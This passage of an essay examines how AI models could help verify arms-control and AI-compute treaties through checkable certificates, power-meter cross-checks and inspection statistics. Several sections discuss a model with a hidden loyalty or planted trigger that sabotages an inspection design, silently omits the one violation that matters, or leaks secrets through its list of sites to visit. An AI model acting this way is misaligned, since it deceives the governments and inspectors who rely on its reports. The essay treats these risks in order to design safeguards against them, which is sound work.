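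The fourth question was necessary because Lean had recently accepted false proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the disproof exploited an error in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the recommended tool for checking proofs from suspicious sources also failed to catch the error. A separately written checker, nanoda, had a different error, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) displayed a nonsense proof that Lean had marked as correct. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

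An honest mathematician is very unlikely to stumble on such a fault, but a state with a reason to deceive would look for one, and AI would help, as GPT-5.6 did in the search that led to the September discovery. Two governments could make this harder by each writing a checker and keeping its code secret until the certificate had arrived. They could also accept a slightly incomplete checker, meaning one that rejects a few valid proofs. Those rejections make extra work for the side that submits the proofs, whereas a checker that accepts invalid proofs is useless against a cheat. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that an experimental checker rejected all 49 invalid proofs in a test and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones.

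### Models trained to give checkable answers

Amit and colleagues proposed training a model to prove each of its answers to a fixed, hand-written checker. Suppose the question is the largest number that divides both 252 and 198, and the model answers 18. The checker first confirms that 18 divides both. The model then supplies the numbers 4 and −5 as a certificate, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

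Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger.

If a model convinces the checker on 90 per cent of questions, and the checker accepts a wrong answer at most 1 per cent of the time, at least 89 per cent of the model's answers are correct. A test score could give a similar average, but an inspector can also use the checker on a single answer, including one based on a file that the host wrote to mislead the model.

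Amit and colleagues tested their methods only on simple arithmetic. One method rewards the model whenever the checker accepts its proof. Researchers have since used a version of this method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to train full-size language models.

For many treaty questions, nobody can write the checker by hand. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed learning the checker by training one network to make convincing arguments and another to judge them. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) develops this approach further. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, who found that such training also made a model's solutions easier for people to check when short of time.

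Training a model to be checkable can make its answers less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) therefore leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second one to write a checkable argument for the same answer. This would suit a treaty because neither government would have to weaken its best model to make that model's findings easier to check.

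A learned checker is not guaranteed to be sound. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model working near the limit of its ability may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones. Each side would also have to trust the checker's weights, and certificates were supposed to remove the need for that kind of trust. A learned checker could still help decide which findings people look at first.

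### Certificates for violations

Suppose a general model reads a company's training logs and concludes that the company hid a banned run. It could report two facts instead of just answering YES: job 3,812 started from a partly trained model with a certain hash, and no job in the log produced a model with that hash. A program of about twenty lines can confirm both. The company might reply that it downloaded the starting model, so the treaty would also have to require a record of every outside model. Then using a starting model that appears in neither the log nor that record would itself be a violation.

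Other findings need a human check. For example, a French report lists one laboratory as closed, but a later Russian notice shows it ordering fermenters. The certificate for this finding is a pair of page references. People who read French and Russian can compare the two pages without knowing how the model found them among millions of pages.

Certificates also make it safer to use many models at once. Each added model brings more false alarms, but the certificate check removes most of these, so an inspector can add models freely. If ten models each find 20 per cent of violations, independently of one another, together they find 89 per cent. Real models share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller.

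Checking a system's findings this way works best with information both sides already have, such as satellite images. In 2021, several groups of private analysts found hundreds of new missile silos in northern China within two months. They could publish the coordinates, and anyone who doubted them could buy a picture of the same spot. Coordinates are a better certificate than the picture, because a government that can fake one image can't easily fake those that other companies' satellites take of the same spot a week later.

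The Federation of American Scientists builds on this in its plan for arms control without inspectors. Radar satellites, which can image through cloud and at night, would continuously monitor air bases, and an AI program would detect and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would point sharper optical cameras at the bombers to photograph the identification codes painted on their wings or fuselages. A person could then read the codes in the photographs and check them against the host's declaration, so only the search depends on AI.

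The host would also open silo doors during a satellite pass, at a time the inspector chose, to show whether the silos held missiles. For some missiles, it would uncover the front section so that inspectors could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads. The pictures could not show whether a cone held a warhead or was a decoy, so the count would give only an upper limit. An upper limit is enough for a treaty that caps warheads, because a host gains little by making its total look larger.

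A government can publish commercial satellite images without revealing how good its spy satellites are, but these images aren't always sharp enough to prove an accusation. In one image with 30-centimetre resolution, five bumps in a submarine's open hatches could be missile canisters or protective seals. The fins that distinguish a nuclear-capable B-52 from an ordinary one are about 30 centimetres long, so each would fill a single pixel at that resolution.

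### Why compliance is harder to prove

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, held that every map of a certain algebraic kind can be reversed by another map of the same kind. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the announcement was 216 characters long. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result in a different proof system, in an entry dated the same day. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers, and its proof took 17 million lines.

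One undeclared silo is enough to prove a treaty violation, just as one counterexample is enough to disprove a general mathematical claim. A claim of compliance covers everything in a country, and it is harder to settle than the mathematical one because no set of axioms determines what is inside every building.

Requiring a complete declaration makes violations easier to prove. If a treaty only limits the host to 700 launchers, a photograph of one launcher doesn't prove a violation. But if the host must also declare every launcher and its location, a photograph of one that isn't on the list is proof, even if the host has far fewer than 700.

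A complete list can sometimes also prove that something can't happen. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and needs special heavy equipment. If a host has only three sets, it can load at most six missiles a day, however many silos it has, because each loading needs a set and no two loadings can use the same set at once. Inspectors can verify this limit without watching the silos, as long as they are sure there is no fourth set. McConnell and colleagues use the same kind of argument to certify that a solution to a matching problem is the largest possible.

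For a treaty on AI, the scarce equipment is chips. Suppose a declared cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the treaty requires states to declare any training run above 10^25 operations. In 90 days, the cluster could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Training rarely uses chips at full speed, so suppose the real maximum is 40 per cent of that, or 3.1 × 10^25. If the declared jobs account for 2.6 × 10^25, only 0.5 × 10^25 is left, which is too little for an undeclared run above the threshold on that cluster.

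This conclusion depends on 40 per cent being the highest efficiency the host's engineers could reach. At 60 per cent, the unexplained amount would be 2.1 × 10^25, enough for two banned runs. Baker and colleagues list estimating this maximum as an unsolved problem. The inspector also has to add up the unexplained amounts from all the clusters, because a host could divide one run among several. And the declared jobs have to be real, which the two sides can check by rerunning a sample.

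None of this covers a cluster that the host hasn't declared. In the agreement that Daley uses as a test case, a joint body would compare records of chip use with inventories of chips. Suppose factories have made a million chips and the inventories account for 985,000. At 40 per cent efficiency, the missing 15,000 could complete a run of 10^25 operations, which would violate the agreement, in less than three weeks. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing staff as one way to find hidden sites. This needs little new technology, but they consider its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well people can lie.

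Fuller accounts also reveal more to rivals. Daley warns that each increase in assurance may expose something of strategic value, and that better AI analysis lets a rival infer more from the same records. A list of every cluster and its workload would show how fast a state's AI research was moving, and in a war it could serve as a target list.

Inspectors under a biological weapons treaty have no equivalent stock of parts to count. A laboratory can grow a large culture from a small sample, so even a complete inventory could be out of date within a month.

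### Using a capable model to design a simple device

A capable model could also do its work before inspections begin. Two governments could have it design a small inspection device and write a proof that the design meets an agreed specification. The governments would examine the device and the proof, and the model would never have access to a warhead or a secret file.

For an information barrier like the Apple IIe prototype, the specification might be:

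The lamp turns green exactly when the chi-squared total is 30 or less, and the program takes the same number of processor cycles for every spectrum.

The first half matters to the inspector, who wants a true result, and the second to the host, because it stops the program from leaking information through the timing of the lamp. The prototype's program is only about 4,000 bytes long, so both halves should be far easier to prove than the mathematics that AI systems proved in 2026. Each side could check the proof with its own software.

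The model would use its capability mainly to choose what the device measures. It could simulate millions of fake warheads and pick the twelve energy ranges that expose the most of them. Nobody would have to repeat that search to use the result. Either side could look for a fake that still passed, and if it found one in simulation, the other side could confirm the flaw by running the same simulation.

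A model with a hidden loyalty to the host could sabotage the choice of energy ranges, for instance by merging two so that an excess in one hides a shortage in the other. The proof would still be valid, because the specification does not mention this trick. But engineers who study twelve ranges have a fair chance of noticing it, and the inspector could use its own model to look for flaws in the design. Both methods would work less well on a trigger spread across billions of weights.

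Such a device can't be a general verifier, however well it is designed. Even the best possible test of whether a container holds a declared type of warhead would not detect that a floor plan omits a locked room. The proof also covers only the chip's design, so the inspector would still have to check that the manufactured chip matches it.

Experience with proved software suggests where mistakes will remain. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes two faults that the proofs did not cover. One, in a part that nobody had written a specification for, could make the program stop working. The other was in the software that the program ran on. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, February 2026) discusses five vulnerabilities, previously published by the company's researchers, in Cryspen's formally verified cryptographic libraries. A device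 with a 4,200-transistor processor and no operating system would contain much less that a proof could fail to cover.

### What a certificate leaves unchecked

A certificate proves only the claim written in the specification. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, and mathematicians agree on what it means. But governments negotiate treaty terms, and either side may want a loophole.

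Writing the checker while negotiating the treaty could expose some of these loopholes. McConnell and colleagues recall that designing checkers revealed hidden assumptions in the specifications for a software library that two of them had built. One program, for example, assumed that every point in a graph had at least one link. A programmer writing a checker for a treaty that limits training runs would soon have to ask whether further training of an old model counts as a new run.

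Some terms will still fail to capture what the parties want. A treaty might require a model to score below a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. A cryptographic proof could confirm that the test ran correctly, but *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that a developer can manipulate the result by choosing the training data, test data or scoring method.

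A certificate also depends on evidence that a host can fake. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, lists camouflage and falsified records among the ways to deceive monitoring instruments. A host could put an inflatable dummy in a silo so that it looked loaded, or cover a missile so that the silo looked empty. In the second case, the checker would correctly confirm that a genuine photograph showed an apparently empty silo, even though the silo held a missile.

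Omissions are the hardest problem. A model biased towards the host can find an undeclared silo and leave it out of its report, which leaves no certificate to check. One remedy is to require an answer for every item. For example, the model would have to label each of 10,000 image tiles as a farm, a warehouse, a silo and so on, and people could recheck 300 of them at random. This would probably expose a model that mislabelled 1 per cent of the tiles, but if the model mislabelled only the tile showing the silo, the sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it.

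For satellite images, the inspector can avoid the problem by running its own model on the same pictures. It can't do this with files that only a jointly approved model may read, such as a company's training logs in a guarded room. Mixing staged violations in with those files could expose a model that misses violations by mistake, but not one with a planted trigger.

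## How much confidence a treaty needs from its verifier

No method can guarantee that a verifier will report every violation. Governments have signed arms treaties without such a guarantee, but they have long argued about how much doubt they can accept.

### Perfect, adequate and effective verification

In the late 1970s, the Carter administration told the US Senate that its missile treaty with the Soviet Union was "adequately" verifiable. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises Congress, explained that officials expressed adequacy as a level of confidence, from very low to high. It also distinguished monitoring, which collects data, from verification, in which a government assesses the data and decides whether a violation matters and how to respond. An AI model can help with both, but only a government can make those decisions.

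One senator, bothered by the word "adequately", asked Defense Secretary Harold Brown how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband told her he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". Krass, who recounts the exchange in his 1985 book, thought this was the right answer for arms control too, because the alternative to a workable standard is no treaty.

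Krass sorted the American debate into three schools. The substantive school, which included the chief SALT I negotiator Gerard Smith, cared about violations large enough to affect the military balance. The legalistic school objected to every violation because it believed a state that gets away with small ones will try larger ones. Krass called the third school metaphysical. Its motto was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", which is true by definition. This school wanted Moscow to prove that it was not cheating, which no state can do. In Krass's account, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations mixed substantive and legalistic views, while the Reagan administration fell somewhere between the legalistic and the metaphysical.

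Reagan's officials changed the standard for treaties from "adequately" to "effectively" verifiable. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* made a serious argument for the stricter standard. It argued that the risk of detection had not deterred Soviet violations and that many of them had been militarily significant. Its examples included the SS-25 missile, which it said broke the SALT II treaty.

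By 1987 the Reagan administration had its own treaty to defend, the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze defended it in a speech preserved in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, which was close to the standard that Carter's officials had called adequate. He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal could offer hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. But Nitze thought hidden missiles would have little military value, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being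 noticed.

Nitze's argument works less well for AI. Building a missile force takes years of visible activity, whereas a banned training run might take weeks, and its owner can copy the finished model in minutes. If the verifier detects the run only after the model has been copied, the treaty "provides information, not a warning", Daley writes. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because laboratories can grow them quickly.

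Even for slower violations, the standard does not specify how likely detection must be. Krass points out that an inspector may want a 90 per cent chance of catching a secret nuclear test, while a 30 per cent chance might be enough to deter a government from trying one. He also describes a proposal to call a ban on producing bomb material adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. Brown predicted that a president who called this level of monitoring adequate would end up on the front page of the New York Times. Secret production of one per cent a year would hardly change the military balance, but it would be enough for at least 1,000 weapons.

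### Assuming the worst of a rival's machine

Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, advise the AI field in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) to design verification that helps governments avoid worst-case thinking. The more dangerous a technology is, the harder it is for a government to dismiss the worst scenarios. For example, fear of a Soviet first strike never entirely left American planning. Good verification can replace some of those fears with information, even if it never catches a violation. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) reports that many American and Russian analysts supported talks on New START partly to keep elements of the previous treaty's verification system in use.

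The opposing case is that an opaque machine gives each side something new to fear. Daley expects the inspected state to judge access by the most that a rival's future AI systems might infer from it. That state then restricts access, which leaves the inspector less certain and inclined to ask for more. Daley concludes that a better monitor can make agreement harder to reach. Krass gave a related warning in 1985 that seeking certainty through ever more intrusive inspection is eventually self-defeating.

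Opponents of a treaty can also exploit a real weakness in its verifier. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. According to Daley, opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of it as reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument about hidden triggers in a model, because nobody can rule them out or say how likely they are. Daley suggests that independent teams test such objections under conditions agreed in advance. A panel trusted by all sides could handle the sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty.

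Panda and McKeon are right about the aim, but advice alone will not stop governments from assuming the worst about a rival's model. It is more practical to limit what the model can do if that assumption is correct. If the most harm it can do is waste a few hours of an inspector's time, both sides can use it without trusting it.

### What an alarm sets off

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites and ten of them are cheating. A general model detects 95 per cent of the cheating sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones:

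0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms

0.02 × 990 = 19.8 false alarms

The model makes few mistakes, but only about one alarm in three is right because there are 99 honest sites for every cheating one. If only one site were cheating, about one alarm in 22 would be right.

Treating each alarm as a breach of the treaty would mean wrongly accusing about 20 sites, which no government would accept. But the model is very useful if human inspectors use the alarms only to decide where to look. Inspectors who visit the 29 or so flagged sites will find nine or ten violations, provided they recognise them. At 29 randomly chosen sites, they would expect to find 0.3.

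The amount of evidence the parties need about the model varies just as much with how they use it. For 95 per cent of alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. Under the 3/n rule, a claim of 2 per cent requires 150 innocent test cases with no false alarms, while a claim of 0.05 per cent requires 6,000. Tests also reveal little about planted faults, so before letting a model declare a breach, each side would need to understand the model's internals far better than anyone currently can. A model that chooses sites for inspection needs much less scrutiny, because inspectors discover its false alarms when they arrive.

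Those visits could still harm the host, because a model secretly loyal to the inspector's government could flag compliant sites that the government's spies want to see. The treaty can limit this risk by capping the number of visits per year, as Khrushchev and Kennedy tried to do in 1963. A cap of 30 assures the host that even such a model cannot send inspectors to more than 30 sites a year.

An alarm could lead to something milder than a visit, such as a written question to the host. That would suit the Biological Weapons Convention, and the parties could then tolerate a higher false alarm rate, provided it stayed low enough that governments kept answering the questions seriously.

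### One computing cluster, checked in layers

Harack and colleagues observe that all verification tools are imperfect, so treaties often need to combine them. One way is to let a general model search for possible violations, use a simple device or checkable evidence to confirm them, and leave the final judgement to people. In the example with 1,000 sites, suppose the simple check confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves about 8.6 true alarms and 0.2 false ones, so about 98 per cent of the confirmed alarms are true. But the check also dismisses about one real violation, which raises the expected number missed from 0.5 to nearly 1.5.

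These figures assume that the two layers make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same forged log, the second adds nothing.

In the earlier example, the declared cluster has 10,000 chips, and the threshold for declaring a training run is 10^25 operations. The general model runs in a jointly guarded room, where it reads the cluster's logs, code and staff messages. It can output only a date range and a reason from a fixed list. In this case, it flags a 40-day period and selects "activity missing from log". Perhaps it found messages in which engineers discussed a failed job that the log does not mention. The inspector does not need to know what prompted the alarm and never learns it.

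The next layer is a power meter, sealed by both sides, on the cluster's supply line. The cluster draws 3 megawatts when idle, and each busy chip adds 0.7 kilowatts. For those 40 days, the log lists only small tests on 500 chips, which should have brought the total to 3.35 megawatts. The meter recorded an average of 8.6 megawatts. The difference, 5.25 megawatts, is enough to run another 7,500 chips. Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, without relying on the model that flagged those dates.

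The meter cannot show what the 7,500 chips were doing. At the same chip speed and 40 per cent efficiency as before, they could have completed a run of about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. At 35 per cent, they would have completed 0.91 × 10^25, below the threshold. The host might also say that the chips were answering customers' questions and that a clerk forgot to log the work. If the host had published hashes of the questions and answers at the time, it could support this claim by providing a sample for the guarded machines to rerun.

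People have to settle the remaining questions. Inspectors can interview the engineers and ask to see the missing records. A joint commission can then decide whether the host broke the treaty, kept careless logs, or did something the treaty does not define. The commission should not treat the model's alarm as evidence, because the case rests on the meter, the log and the host's answers. The 5.25 megawatts would still need an explanation even if the model had flagged the cluster for a bad reason or none.

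Timing matters as much as accuracy. If the two sides compare the meter with the log only once a quarter, the host may finish the run and copy the model before anyone asks about a mismatch. Weekly comparisons would reveal the mismatch before the run was a fifth complete. The treaty would also have to let inspectors in within days, because a delay like the eight-day standoff over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk would use up another fifth of the run.

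Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the authority and precedents needed to close its gaps quickly when governments want to.

### When the model stays silent

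The first layer is the weak point of this design, because nobody visits a site that the model wrongly ignores. A model with a hidden loyalty to the host can flag compliant sites and minor violations at the usual rate while leaving out the one site that matters. Its record will look excellent, since inspectors will keep finding violations where it sends them.

One remedy is to reserve some visits for sites chosen at random, with both sides contributing to the random numbers. Suppose the model is hiding ten cheating sites among the 1,000. Inspectors would need about 35 random visits for a 30 per cent chance of finding at least one, and about 205 for a 90 per cent chance. Under Krass's distinction, satisfying an inspector therefore takes about six times as many visits as deterring a violator. If the ten sites kept cheating, 35 random visits a year would have an 83 per cent chance of catching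 at least one within five years. But random visits, like spot checks on reruns, are weak against a single violation. If the model is hiding only one site, a 30 per cent chance of finding it takes 300 visits.

Simple devices can cover some of that gap if they run everywhere all the time, not only after the model raises an alarm. In the cluster example, a small program could compare the power meter with the log every week at every declared site. This would reveal the mismatch of 5.25 megawatts even if the general model did not flag it. The model would still be useful for violations that don't create this kind of mismatch, such as a banned run logged as forty permitted ones.

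Each side could also supply a model to read the same files in the guarded room, and an alarm from either would lead to a visit. The inspector has no reason to supply a model that protects the host. If both models have the error rates in the earlier example and their mistakes are independent, they will miss almost nothing between them, but false alarms will rise to about 39 and only one alarm in five will be correct. The later layers can handle the extra false alarms with about 20 more visits.

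The host, however, has let a rival's model read its secrets. The choice of 29 sites from a list of 1,000 can carry more than 180 hidden bits, so the model could leak information through even a plain list of places to visit. A small program could mix the model's choices with random ones, drop a few, and release the list in alphabetical order. This would garble a hidden message, although careful encoding might preserve part of it. Adding random sites would also make a visit less of an accusation, because nobody outside the room would know whether the model or chance had picked the site.

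### A separate AI for each state

Some of these problems disappear if the two governments don't share a model. Each could run its own AI on satellite images, trade records and whatever else it can collect, and show the other side only the evidence. Intelligence agencies already work roughly like this. Neither government would have to inspect its rival's weights, and each could replace its model whenever it liked and keep its methods secret.

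This is probably the best arrangement for outside data, but it is less useful for what happens inside a computer. Harack and colleagues note that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of one another's computing, so checks made without the host's cooperation show its activities only in broad outline. In the cluster example, an inspector with satellites might see the cooling equipment running hard but would have no log to compare it with.

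Evidence is also less persuasive when only an expert can read it. The photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962 would have meant little to an untrained viewer. Krass quotes McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, who recalled that Kennedy was convinced by his experts' certainty rather than by the pictures themselves. Two decades later, American officials showed journalists infrared films that supposedly proved Nicaragua was shipping arms to rebels in El Salvador. One reporter saw only "fuzzy white objects". An AI that detects a violation in a faint pattern across a thousand images may convince only the government that owns it.

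Krass thought that trust within a government might matter more to arms control than trust between governments. Leaders cannot analyse the raw data, so they depend on experts, who come under pressure. A February 1988 newspaper article preserved in the CIA file reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet SS-20 force. Moscow had declared 650 of the missiles, and the estimate had become an obstacle to the INF Treaty. A national AI model would not end such pressure. An official who disliked its estimate could reword the prompt until the model produced an estimate they preferred, without anyone having to resign in protest. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring the agency to fix its prompts in advance and keep every result.

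Weaker states lose the most. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed an "Open Skies" agreement that would let the United States and the Soviet Union freely photograph each other's territory from the air. The two sides would formally have had equal rights, but the photographs would have helped the United States more. Krass cites documents showing that it already had the weapons for a nuclear attack on Soviet forces and mainly lacked a good list of targets. Equal access to data similarly favors a state with a leading AI model over one without.

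A country without such a model can check a reported violation by buying a satellite picture or comparing two documents, but it can't search for violations itself. It would depend on stronger states to report one another's cheating, and they might keep quiet, perhaps to protect an ally or to save the accusation for a better moment. Meanwhile, those states could easily find its own mistakes. This hardly matters in a treaty between the United States and China, but it matters more in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has nearly two hundred members.

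An international secretariat could run a general model for all members and give them the same leads. The Lowy Institute's proposal for a multilateral body with Australian help is a step toward this. The members would again be sharing a model that none of them can fully inspect, so they should use it only to suggest where to look. The stronger states would still run their own models, and if they found a violation that the secretariat's model had missed, the other members would have reason to examine that model.
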